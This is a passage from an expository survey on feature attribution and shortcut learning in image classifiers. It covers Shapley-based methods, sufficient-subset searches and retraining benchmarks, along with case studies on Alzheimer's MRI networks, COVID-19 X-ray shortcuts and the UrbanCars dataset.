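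Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. With an empty reference image, it gives each cue in their either-cue network half the credit. But its basic rule works poorly for networks that need both inputs. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, say 3 and 2, the rule gives all the credit to the input of 2. To fix this, Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule that approximates Shapley values more closely.

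### Removing a cue and keeping it alone

A network that ignored both cues and answered from the background would produce the same zeros as the either-cue network, because removing one cue would not lower its output. Comparing the output for an image containing only one cue with the output for an image containing neither distinguishes the two networks. Either cue alone raises the output by 1 in the either-cue network and by 0 in the network that uses the background.

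Testing both what happens when each cue is removed and what happens when each is kept alone distinguishes all five networks, the four in the table and this one. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) calls these summaries "remove individual" and "include individual". With two cues, removing the first produces the same image as keeping the second alone, so the tests differ only in what they compare that image with. With more cues, the tests use different images.

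*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines a similar pair of measures for attribution maps. One compares the network's confidence on the whole image with its confidence on only the features the map ranks highest. The other measures how far confidence falls when those features are removed. If a map ranks one cue first, an either-cue network stays confident in both tests, while a both-required network loses confidence in both. Reporting only one measure would make a correct map look bad for one of these networks.

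A score for how the cues interact also helps. If f(1,0) is the output with only the first cue, the interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This is −1 for the either-cue network, +1 for the both-required network and 0 for the averaging network. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested attribution methods on artificial data built from logical rules such as AND and OR. Every method missed needed information in some situations, and many gave positive scores to inputs unrelated to the label. Scores for pairs of inputs made the logical relations easier to distinguish.

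These tests don't cover every case. Suppose a network needs any two of three cues, a rule that only testing the cues in pairs reveals. Removing one cue changes nothing, and keeping one alone isn't enough, so every cue scores zero on both tests. The interaction between two cues is +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present, so it also averages zero. The Shapley values are one third each, the same as for a network that averages all three cues.

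Whether a network appears to average two cues or to need only one can also depend on which output a researcher measures. Suppose a network's logit is −5 with neither cue, 5 with one and 15 with both. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.007, 0.993 and 1. Removing one cue from an image with both barely changes the probability, so either cue seems to be enough. But it lowers the logit by 10, half of its full range, as in the averaging network.

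The statistics of the data don't determine how to share the credit either. *MCIR* (2026) scores a feature by how much information it adds to a chosen set of related features. If two features are exact copies and each is in the other's set, neither adds information, so both score zero. If the researcher leaves the second feature out of the first one's set, the first gets all the credit, but only because of that choice.

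### Attribution methods on a network built by hand

The networks in *AttributionLab* are large enough to test real attribution methods. The main network takes an image of several coloured patches on a plain background and has to identify the colour that covers the most pixels. Zhang and colleagues set its weights so that it recognises each colour and then counts the matching pixels.

To recognise the number 5, for example, one group of units outputs 1 for whole numbers above 4, and another outputs 1 for whole numbers above 5. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 1 for the number 5 and 0 for every other whole number. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and later layers add up the matches. One of these networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights.

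The researchers scored each map on precision (how much of its highlighting falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it highlights). They combined the two into a single score between 0 and 1 and counted anything below 0.5 as a failure. A method that fails can't be trusted on every network of this kind, but one that passes may still fail on other networks.

Several methods passed only with the right settings:

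- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often couldn't tell whether they counted for or against the label.
- LIME, which divides the image into segments and scores each one, passed when a modern segmentation model drew the segments and failed with an older segmentation algorithm.
- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed with an incorrect baseline such as black.
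- Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, found most of the pixels that supported the label, but blurring made it less precise.

The result for black and dark grey is worrying because ordinary photographs have no known correct baseline. With a black baseline, integrated gradients can credit every dark grey background pixel, since each one differs from black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist on which researchers state the baseline and what they count as a feature. Its main cautions for images include the baseline and unfamiliar inputs. It lists correlated features as a main caution for tabular data but not for images, although redundant cues cause the same problem in images.

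The *AttributionLab* network doesn't test for that problem. It is designed so that adding or removing any relevant pixel changes the output, and all relevant pixels matter equally. This makes the ground truth clear, but it also makes the network more like the averaging network than the either-cue one. Occlusion passes the *AttributionLab* test with the right baseline, but it would assign zero to both cues in an either-cue network.

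### Searching for sufficient regions

A method can search for parts of the image that are enough by themselves to produce the network's answer, instead of scoring each pixel. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define a *sufficient input subset* as a minimal set of features that keeps the network's output above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked, usually with average values.

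Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the procedure masks pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose masking lowers the output least, until none are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored pixels form the first subset. The procedure masks each subset it finds and searches the remaining pixels for another, stopping when those pixels can't bring the output up to the threshold.

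With a threshold of 0.9, the either-cue network gives two subsets, one for each cue. The network that uses only the first cue gives one subset containing that cue, and the both-required network gives one subset containing both. The averaging network also gives one subset containing both cues, because either cue alone raises its output only to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives two subsets, like the either-cue network, so it is worth trying more than one threshold.

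Carter and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one of similar accuracy on handwritten digits. For images of the digit 4, the subsets of pixels that were enough for the convolutional network to recognize the digit were mostly short, continuous strokes, while the fully connected network's subsets were spread over the whole digit. A subset that was enough for one network usually wasn't enough for the other.

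Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. For every CIFAR-10 image, they kept the 5% of pixels that remained longest in the backward search and set the rest to zero. The table gives their results for ResNet18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2 |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8 |
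| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0 |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3 |

Four people who looked at 100 images with only the selected pixels visible got 19.2% right on average. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for a network given the full images.

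The researchers conclude that these small sets of pixels are real statistical patterns that networks can use to classify new images. The retrained networks are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the selection of pixels can reveal the label. The search keeps the pixels that make the first network most confident in its answer, so their positions depend on that answer, and a new network could learn to infer the label from them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, warn about this kind of leak. Random pixels can't leak the label this way, so the 51.3% in the last row, about five times the chance level, is cleaner evidence of redundancy.

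The selected pixels also depended heavily on the network. A second ResNet18, with a different random initialisation, classified only 25.8% of the first one's pixel sets correctly, and two other architectures classified 29.2% and 27.5% correctly. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely on different patterns. But the search looks through an enormous number of pixel sets for one that a particular network classifies with high confidence, so some of the difference may come from quirks that matter little on the full image.

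The search procedure also affects which pixels are selected. For one network, the selected pixels were concentrated along the bottom of the image, which the researchers traced to how the procedure broke ties. A faster, gradient-based version found different sets of pixels, mostly near the edges. Every set was sufficient, so both versions were correct, but no set should be read as a map of everything the network uses.

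In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) estimated how often a network has more than one sufficient region. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal groups of squares that kept at least 90% of the VGG network's original confidence. About 80% of the images had such a group covering at most about a fifth of the image.

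The widest search found two sufficient regions with no squares in common in 15% of the images, and more than two in about 3%. A narrower search found two regions in 11% of the images and three in 2%, so even the widest search may have missed some. For roughly one image in six, the network behaved at least partly like the either-cue network, which a single heatmap doesn't show. In a study of 100 people, those who saw a diagram of several regions were better at predicting which of two partly covered images the network would classify more confidently.

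### Are deleted regions a fair test?

All these tests cover or blank out part of the image, and a network may fail simply because it has never seen images like that. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs got 0.5% of these images right, but one trained on images altered in the same way got 63.5%. Missing information therefore doesn't explain most of the first network's drop in accuracy.

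Zhang and colleagues reproduced this problem in their hand-built network by adding channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They ranked attribution methods by two tests, one that gradually deletes pixels and one that gradually inserts them, and measured each ranking's correlation with the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the extra channels, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion.

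Hooker and colleagues propose retraining as a remedy. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), they delete the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest in every training and test image, train a new network, and measure its accuracy. They treat a larger drop in accuracy as evidence of a better map. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Redundant cues can make a correct map fail ROAR. Suppose a map correctly shows that a network uses only the edge object. ROAR removes that object from every image, and a new network trained on the altered images learns to use the central object and scores 100%. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone. They recommend deleting different amounts and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but not which cue the original network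 used.

ROAR also gives blurry maps better scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring can't add any information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant designed to reduce ROAR's problems.

Redundancy between neighbouring pixels probably explains much of this. When Song and colleagues deleted a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained network still got 71.0% right. When they deleted a single rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28.2%. Scattered deletions leave similar pixels nearby, but a rectangle removes those too.

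Hesse and colleagues fine-tune a network on ImageNet instead of training a new one for every attribution map. They divide each image into 16 patches and delete one random patch from half of the training images. To test a map, they delete each patch in turn, record how much the logit for the correct class falls, and check whether the map ranks the patches in the same order. The random deletions in training don't depend on the image or its label, so the network can't infer the label from them.

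A score of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Among methods that work with any network, a version of integrated gradients scored highest on ResNet-50, at 0.255. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small patches it examines separately, scored 0.797. In such a network, deleting one patch measures that patch's contribution well.

When either of two patches is enough for a network to classify an image, deleting only one changes nothing, so a map that highlights both scores worse than one that ignores both. Some of the gap between ResNet-50 and BagNet may therefore come from redundancy in ResNet-50's decisions rather than from bad maps. Measuring logits instead of probabilities reduces the problem, because a logit can fall while the probability stays near 1. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that such tests treat each patch as independent.

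Training on images with deletions may also change which cues the network uses. For each image, Hesse and colleagues found the patch whose deletion did the most harm. Fine-tuning on images with deletions raised ResNet-50's accuracy without that patch from 41.9% to 54.0%, while its accuracy on intact images rose only from 76.1% to 76.9%. Perhaps blank patches no longer confused the network, but it could also have learned to use other parts of the image when its usual cue was missing. The second change would turn a network that uses one cue into an either-cue network.

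The researchers argue that fine-tuning changed the network very little. The probability that the fine-tuned network gave the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and its Grad-CAM maps were also similar to the original's. But similar outputs on intact images, like equal held-out scores, are weak evidence of this when cues are redundant. Researchers who know the cues can use cue randomisation instead, which avoids blank patches.

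## Medical scans in which the important region changes between runs

Researchers can randomise a cue only if they know what it is. In a medical scan they often don't, because a disease can alter several parts of an organ at once and a network may use signs that doctors don't look for. In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) searched for the important regions instead. They trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and checked whether retraining changed which regions mattered.

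### A mask that restores grey matter

Alzheimer's disease destroys grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. The researchers converted each MRI scan into a map of the probability of grey matter at every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. They warped every brain to a standard shape so that a given voxel lies in roughly the same place in everyone. The study used scans of 336 patients and 330 healthy people from ADNI, a research collection. The researchers set aside 100 people from each group for testing and used an Australian collection, AIBL, as a second test set.

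After training a convolutional network to separate patients from healthy people, they froze it and looked for a mask that would make the patients look healthy to it. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each voxel u and changes a scan X into

X′(u) = m(u) X(u) + (1 − m(u)) μ

with μ set to 1. A mask value of 1 leaves the voxel alone, and a value of 0 turns it into certain grey matter, as if the lost tissue had grown back. The best mask minimises

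loss = λ₁ Σ |1 − m(u)|^β₁ + λ₂ Σ |∇m(u)|^β₂ + f(X′)

where f is the network's score for the correct diagnosis. The first term keeps the mask small, the second keeps it smooth, and the third makes it fool the network. The researchers fitted one mask per network to all the patients in the training and validation data whom that network had diagnosed correctly.

### Five data splits and five repeated runs

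The researchers divided the remaining ADNI subjects into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part held back for validation. They also trained five networks on the first of these splits, each with a different initialisation. On the test set, the networks from the five splits had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for patients and for healthy people) between 0.86 and 0.90.

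They compared the masks in two ways. For the network-based measure, they applied one network's mask to patients' scans, showed the masked scans to another network, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. A value near 1 means the mask doesn't disturb the second network, so high values indicate that the two networks' masks differ. For the regional measure, they added up how much of each mask fell in each of 120 brain regions and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, so high values indicate that the masks are similar.

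| Masks compared | Network-based difference | Regional similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Networks from different data splits | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Networks from different runs on one split | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Different patients, same network | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Same patient at different visits, same network | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| ADNI patients and AIBL patients, same network | below 0.001 | 0.94 on average |

By both measures, retraining on the same data changed the mask more than switching to another patient did. Changing the data split as well made little further difference. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues tentatively conclude that the regions a network relies on depend mainly on its initialisation and the training process.

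The evidence that the data matter little is limited, because any two of the splits share three quarters of their training subjects. The patient comparisons also differ in method, because the masks for single scans had penalties on size and roughness 100 times as strong as those for group masks. The last row is a better baseline because it compares group masks with each other, and against it the effect of retraining looks even larger. Changing the mask settings can also change the result. Raising β₂ from 1 to 3 gave a regional similarity of 0.70, about the same as retraining, although neighbouring settings gave at least 0.90. Every network used the same settings, so they can't explain the differences between runs.

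For each of the five data splits, the five most heavily masked regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, both of which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage. The amygdala appeared in three of the five lists and the thalamus in one. Since the brain has a hippocampus on each side, one network might rely mainly on the left and another on the right. This would be a naturally occurring version of the left and right patches, except that the two sides are not exact copies and neither is enough for a perfect diagnosis.

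### Different regions, or several regions each

Two networks can have different masks because they use different regions, or because each uses several regions and the search for a small mask finds only the one that can be restored with the smallest mask. Suppose that the hippocampus and the amygdala have both shrunk in every patient and are the same size. A network adds a number for each shrunken region, subtracts 5, and outputs "Alzheimer's" if the result is positive.

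| | Added for hippocampus | Added for amygdala | Score for a patient | Score with hippocampus restored | Score with amygdala restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Network B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Network C | 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Network D | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

Networks A and B use different regions, while C and D both use the hippocampus and the amygdala, with slightly different weights. The smallest mask that changes a network's answer covers the hippocampus for A and C, and the amygdala for B and D. A's mask doesn't change B's answer, and C's mask doesn't change D's, so the masks make C and D look as different as A and B.

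Some kinds of shared use don't fit the results. If either shrunken region were enough for a diagnosis, a mask would have to restore both to change it. If all the networks needed both regions to be shrunken for a diagnosis, restoring either would change any network's diagnosis, and the network-based difference would be near 0 instead of 0.82.

The masks may also exploit quirks of individual networks. Scans of real brains don't contain solid blocks marked as certain grey matter, and a search aimed at one network may find voxels where that network reacts strongly to such a block. The masks worked on patients from the other collection, so they aren't fitted to noise in particular scans, but a quirk of the network would also carry over to new patients.

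A better test would replace each region of the scan separately for every network and record the change in the score, including for regions outside the mask. Replacing the amygdala would leave A's score at 5 but lower C's to 1. Searching for a second mask that excludes the hippocampus wouldn't be enough, because restoring the amygdala doesn't change either network's answer.

Tissue used to replace a region of a scan should come from real brains. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes a *swap test* by Nigri and colleagues, which exchanges patches between a patient's scan and a reference scan. This is possible because the brains are aligned. Swapping regions in both directions, one at a time and in combination, would be a form of cue randomisation. If the important regions still differed between runs, the networks would really be using different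 regions.

### Repeated runs on other scans

Few studies check whether their explanation maps stay the same after retraining. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) reviewed 75 studies and found that 62 didn't test the robustness of their explanations. It also cites evidence that networks trained identically except for their random initialisations can have markedly different explanations.

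The amount of variation depends on the measure. Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Agree to Disagree* (not the D-BAT paper with the same main title), fine-tuned copies of DenseNet-121 that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays with about 76% accuracy. They made attribution maps for pairs of copies and trained a simple classifier to tell which copy each map came from. They defined the consistency of the maps as 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is that classifier's accuracy. For copies with different seeds, consistency was 33% with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and 20% with integrated gradients, so the classifier must have identified the right copy about 83% and 90% of the time, respectively.

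Two copies can score low on this measure even if both depend mostly on the same area of the lungs, because a faint but systematic difference in the background would be enough to tell them apart. The differences in the published examples are partly in the lungs and heart and partly in the background.

The architecture also matters. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* correlated saliency maps between networks trained to diagnose glaucoma on different splits of retinal photographs. The median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception.

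How much the important region changes between runs also depends on the attribution method. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a test of four methods on repeated training runs for Alzheimer's diagnosis. The distance between the average maps was about ten times smaller for three of the methods than for the fourth, occlusion. Outside medicine, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports highly consistent Grad-CAM maps across ten seeds for networks that judge how authentic an image looks. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that any claim of stability should name the attribution method, since results from one method can't establish that a network's explanations are stable in general.

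When the architecture changes too, the differences can be very large. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) trained seven architectures on 192 brain scans. Their accuracies didn't differ significantly, but four failed a check requiring at least half of the highlighting to fall inside the brain. For the two architectures with the most plausible maps, the top 1% of voxels that distinguished patients from healthy people didn't overlap at all. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few scans, some networks may have been memorising images.

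### Ranking regions to locate a shortcut

OSCAR, the method that correlates the importance of image regions between networks, uses maps for a different purpose. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, designed it to test whether a network relies on a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex, and to find where in the image the relevant cues are. It compares three networks:

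- the *test model*, which may have learned the shortcut
- a *baseline model*, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced across the labels
- an *attribute model*, trained on the balanced data to predict the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides each attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by their average score, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one list of ranks per network: T for the test model, B for the baseline and S for the attribute model.

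A high correlation between T and S could mean that the test model relies on sex, or just that every network pays attention to the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore fits a straight line that predicts T from B and keeps the errors, e_T. It does the same for S to get e_S. The three measures are

pairwise correlation = corr(T, S)

partial correlation = corr(e_T, e_S)

deviation-based correlation = corr(e_T, S)

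A high partial correlation means that the test model departs from the baseline in the same regions as the attribute model does.

Achara and colleagues built strong shortcuts into the test models' training data. In the X-ray set, 4,975 images came from men without fluid around the lungs and 4,975 from women with it. Only 25 came from men with fluid and 25 from women without it, so sex and fluid were almost redundant. The table gives the partial correlations, shown as a range where the researchers tried several ways of dividing the image.

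| Images | Label | Potential shortcut | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA face photographs | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | not tested |

As the researchers added training examples that broke the shortcut, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces, while accuracy on the worst-affected group rose. Decodability barely changed, since a simple classifier could read a patient's sex from ResNet50's features almost as well after balanced training as after training with the shortcut. OSCAR evidently measures something closer to reliance on the shortcut than to decodability.

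The agreement between coarse and fine grids is weaker evidence than it appears. ResNet50's Grad-CAM map has only 7 × 7 cells at this image size, and the researchers enlarged it before dividing it into at least 196 regions, so neighbouring regions share much of the same information.

Each region's contribution to the partial correlation shows where the shortcut may be. To test this, Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the suspected regions inside the trained network and increased the weight of regions associated with the task. For ResNet50 on the faces, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Moving the same weights to the wrong places gave 21.1%, so the location mattered. On the X-rays the method did little, raising that group's accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet50 and lowering it slightly for InceptionV3. Cues to a patient's sex may be spread across the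 whole chest, and the fluid isn't always in the same place.

### Why both studies can be right

Achara and colleagues accept that attribution maps vary between seeds. It was the correlations that stayed stable, across 100 copies of each model.

Stable correlations only loosely limit how much the underlying rankings vary. If two rankings each have a correlation of r with the same third ranking, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1. This minimum is 0.84 when r = 0.96, so the two rankings must be similar, but it is only 0.16 when r = 0.76. The same limit applies to the errors in the partial correlation, and it is even looser in practice because the attribute model was also retrained.

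The cues also differed. In OSCAR's training data, one strong shortcut was available in 99.5% of the face photographs and X-rays, and models seem to have learned it whatever the seed, much as models trained on the four-part collages learned the digit with every seed. In the Alzheimer's scans, several neighbouring regions shrink together and may be about equally useful, so the seed can have more influence on which regions a model uses.

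The networks differed in other ways that could affect stability. OSCAR's networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and its face and X-ray networks learned from about 10,000 images. The MRI networks started from random weights and learned from about 370 people, many of whom had several scans. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suggest that more data and pretraining might help. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* reports consistent regional importance over 20 repetitions with 10,000 brain scans, although the task was to classify age and gender. Pretraining alone doesn't make maps identical, since the maps of Watson and colleagues differed even though their networks were also pretrained.

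The main test of OSCAR's stability used face photographs, so the two studies haven't measured the same thing on the same scans. Applying both methods to one large group of Alzheimer's networks would show whether the regional ranking stays the same while the smallest effective mask moves.

### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

Researchers found that a non-medical cue competed with signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, many networks appeared to detect the infection almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; published in a journal in 2021) recreated the usual way of training these networks. They combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 images from a collection of COVID-19 cases, taken mostly from scientific publications and websites. All the positive images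 came from the second source, so any cue that revealed the source was almost enough to classify an image.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the network gives a random positive scan a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. They also built a second dataset from two Spanish collections. Both came from the same region, but the positive scans still came from one collection and the negative scans from the other. The table gives their results as the mean and standard deviation over repeated training runs.

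| Training data | New scans from the same sources | Scans from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and published cases | 0.992 ± 0.006 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| Spanish collections | 0.995 ± 0.003 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |

The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, described this as accuracy falling by half. More exactly, the first network's advantage over chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted a scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

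The runs also differed much more on the other dataset, as one would expect if they had learned different mixtures of cues. This evidence is only suggestive, because the runs used different random splits of the data and scores near 1 have little room to vary. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave points out that a published training recipe can produce a range of models because of this randomness.

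To find the cues, the researchers made attribution maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained a separate pair of networks to turn negative scans into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but they often changed the letters and the image borders too.

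Neither method proves that the classifier depends on the letters, so DeGrave and colleagues made conflict images by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative scan. The negative scan's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to almost even. The positive scan's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. Both changes were larger than almost all the changes produced by swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In another negative scan, moving the shoulders to the top corners, their usual place in positive scans, raised the log odds by about 6.5 but left the probability below 1%. The letters and the shoulders' position both influenced the network's prediction, but neither fully determined it.

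Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so even the 0.76 may partly depend on non-medical cues.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, searched the datasets themselves for particular shortcuts. It used classifiers that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If one of them can separate positive from negative scans, that property is a potential shortcut. The study found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. This method can rule out only the shortcuts it tests for. A sharpness classifier, for example, can't detect a letter in the corner of a scan.

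## Car photographs in which removing one shortcut strengthens another

If the letters had been removed from the COVID-19 X-rays, the networks could still have used other non-medical cues. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of suppressing only one of two shortcuts. The title refers to the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

### A car, a background and a nearby object

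Each picture in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the centre, a background scene, and a smaller object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background can be urban (an alley or crosswalk) or rural (a forest or field road), and the object can be urban (a fire hydrant or stop sign) or rural (a cow or horse).

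The training set has 4,000 pictures of each kind of car. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of them. They match independently, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 pictures. The label always follows from body type. The background and the object each have a precision of 0.95, so they are not quite sufficient, but they are nearly redundant with body type.

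The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car, background and object. Li and colleagues first calculate *in-distribution accuracy*, which weights each combination by how common it is in training. They then measure accuracy on conflict images in which the background, the object, or both are reversed. They call each difference from in-distribution accuracy a gap.

An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower with the background reversed, 11.2 points lower with the object reversed, and 69.2 points lower with both reversed. With both reversed, accuracy was 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network usually followed the two shortcuts instead of the car.

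The network must still have used the car to some extent. A network that used only the background and object could reach at most 95% accuracy in distribution, because neither cue is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

These figures are averages over six runs. *Sebra* (2025) lists their spread as 5.1 points for the object gap and 1.4 for the background gap, which suggests that reliance on the object varied more with the seed. Some of this variation may come from when training stopped, because Li and colleagues chose each run's stopping point by accuracy on the worst combination. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, rebuilt the dataset and trained every run to the end. Over three seeds, the spread was only 0.3 points for the object gap and 0.5 for the background gap.

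### Suppressing one shortcut at a time

Some methods need a label for the background or object in each training picture. GroupDRO sorts the pictures into groups by car and shortcut, and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Subsampling discards pictures until all the groups are the same size. The table gives the gaps Li and colleagues found, in percentage points.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
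|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Subsampling with only background labels keeps about 200 pictures in each of four groups. The background no longer predicts the label, but the object still matches the label in about 95% of the remaining pictures. The object is now the easiest cue for fitting the labels, and the object gap more than tripled.

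The smaller training set may have contributed, since a network is less likely to learn body types from 800 pictures than from 8,000. But GroupDRO uses every picture, and its object gap still more than doubled. Subsampling with both sets of labels leaves only about 80 pictures, which explains why its small gaps came with an in-distribution accuracy of just 71.1%.

A classifier can also rely heavily on a cue even when reversing that cue alone lowers its accuracy only slightly. GroupDRO with background labels lost only 4.2 points when the background was reversed but the object still matched the car. When the object was already reversed, it lost another 29.6 points if the background was reversed too. The subsampled network lost nothing more in that second comparison, so it had stopped using the background.

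Other methods try to find the exceptions without shortcut labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. Its effect depends on which shortcut the first network has learned when its training stops. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

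When JTT used the mistakes from the first pass, the background gap shrank to 8.1 points and the object gap grew from 11.2 to 13.3. That increase is small compared with the spread between runs, so it is weak evidence by itself. When JTT used the mistakes from the second pass, the object gap shrank to 5.3 points and the background gap grew to 23.3, which is more convincing evidence. In Alavi's version of the dataset, JTT reduced the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points and increased the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4.

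### Why a gap can widen without more reliance

Removing one shortcut can make a network learn the other more strongly, as happened with the subsampled pictures. In the texture and digit experiments, networks similarly returned to an easy cue once it became predictive. Alavi points out that accuracy can also fall when the network relies on the remaining shortcut only as much as before.

Alavi analyses a linear classifier whose cues make independent errors. Once the classifier has been trained on unlimited data, a cue with precision p adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the score for the correct label if the cue points to that label, and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. The classifier is right when the total is positive.

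Suppose the car has a precision of 0.9, because body types are hard to recognise, and the background and object each have 0.95. The car then contributes 2.2 to the total and each shortcut 2.9. The table shows this total for images in which the car points to the correct label, before and after randomising the background in training so that the classifier learns to ignore it.

| Misleading cues | Score with both shortcuts in use | Score with the background ignored |
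|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Background | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Object | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 |

The object's contribution is 2.9 in both columns. Images with a misleading object still go from correctly to incorrectly classified, because a correct background had been helping the car outweigh the object. The lowest score in the table rises from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that suppressing another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination in this model, although it can lower accuracy on others.

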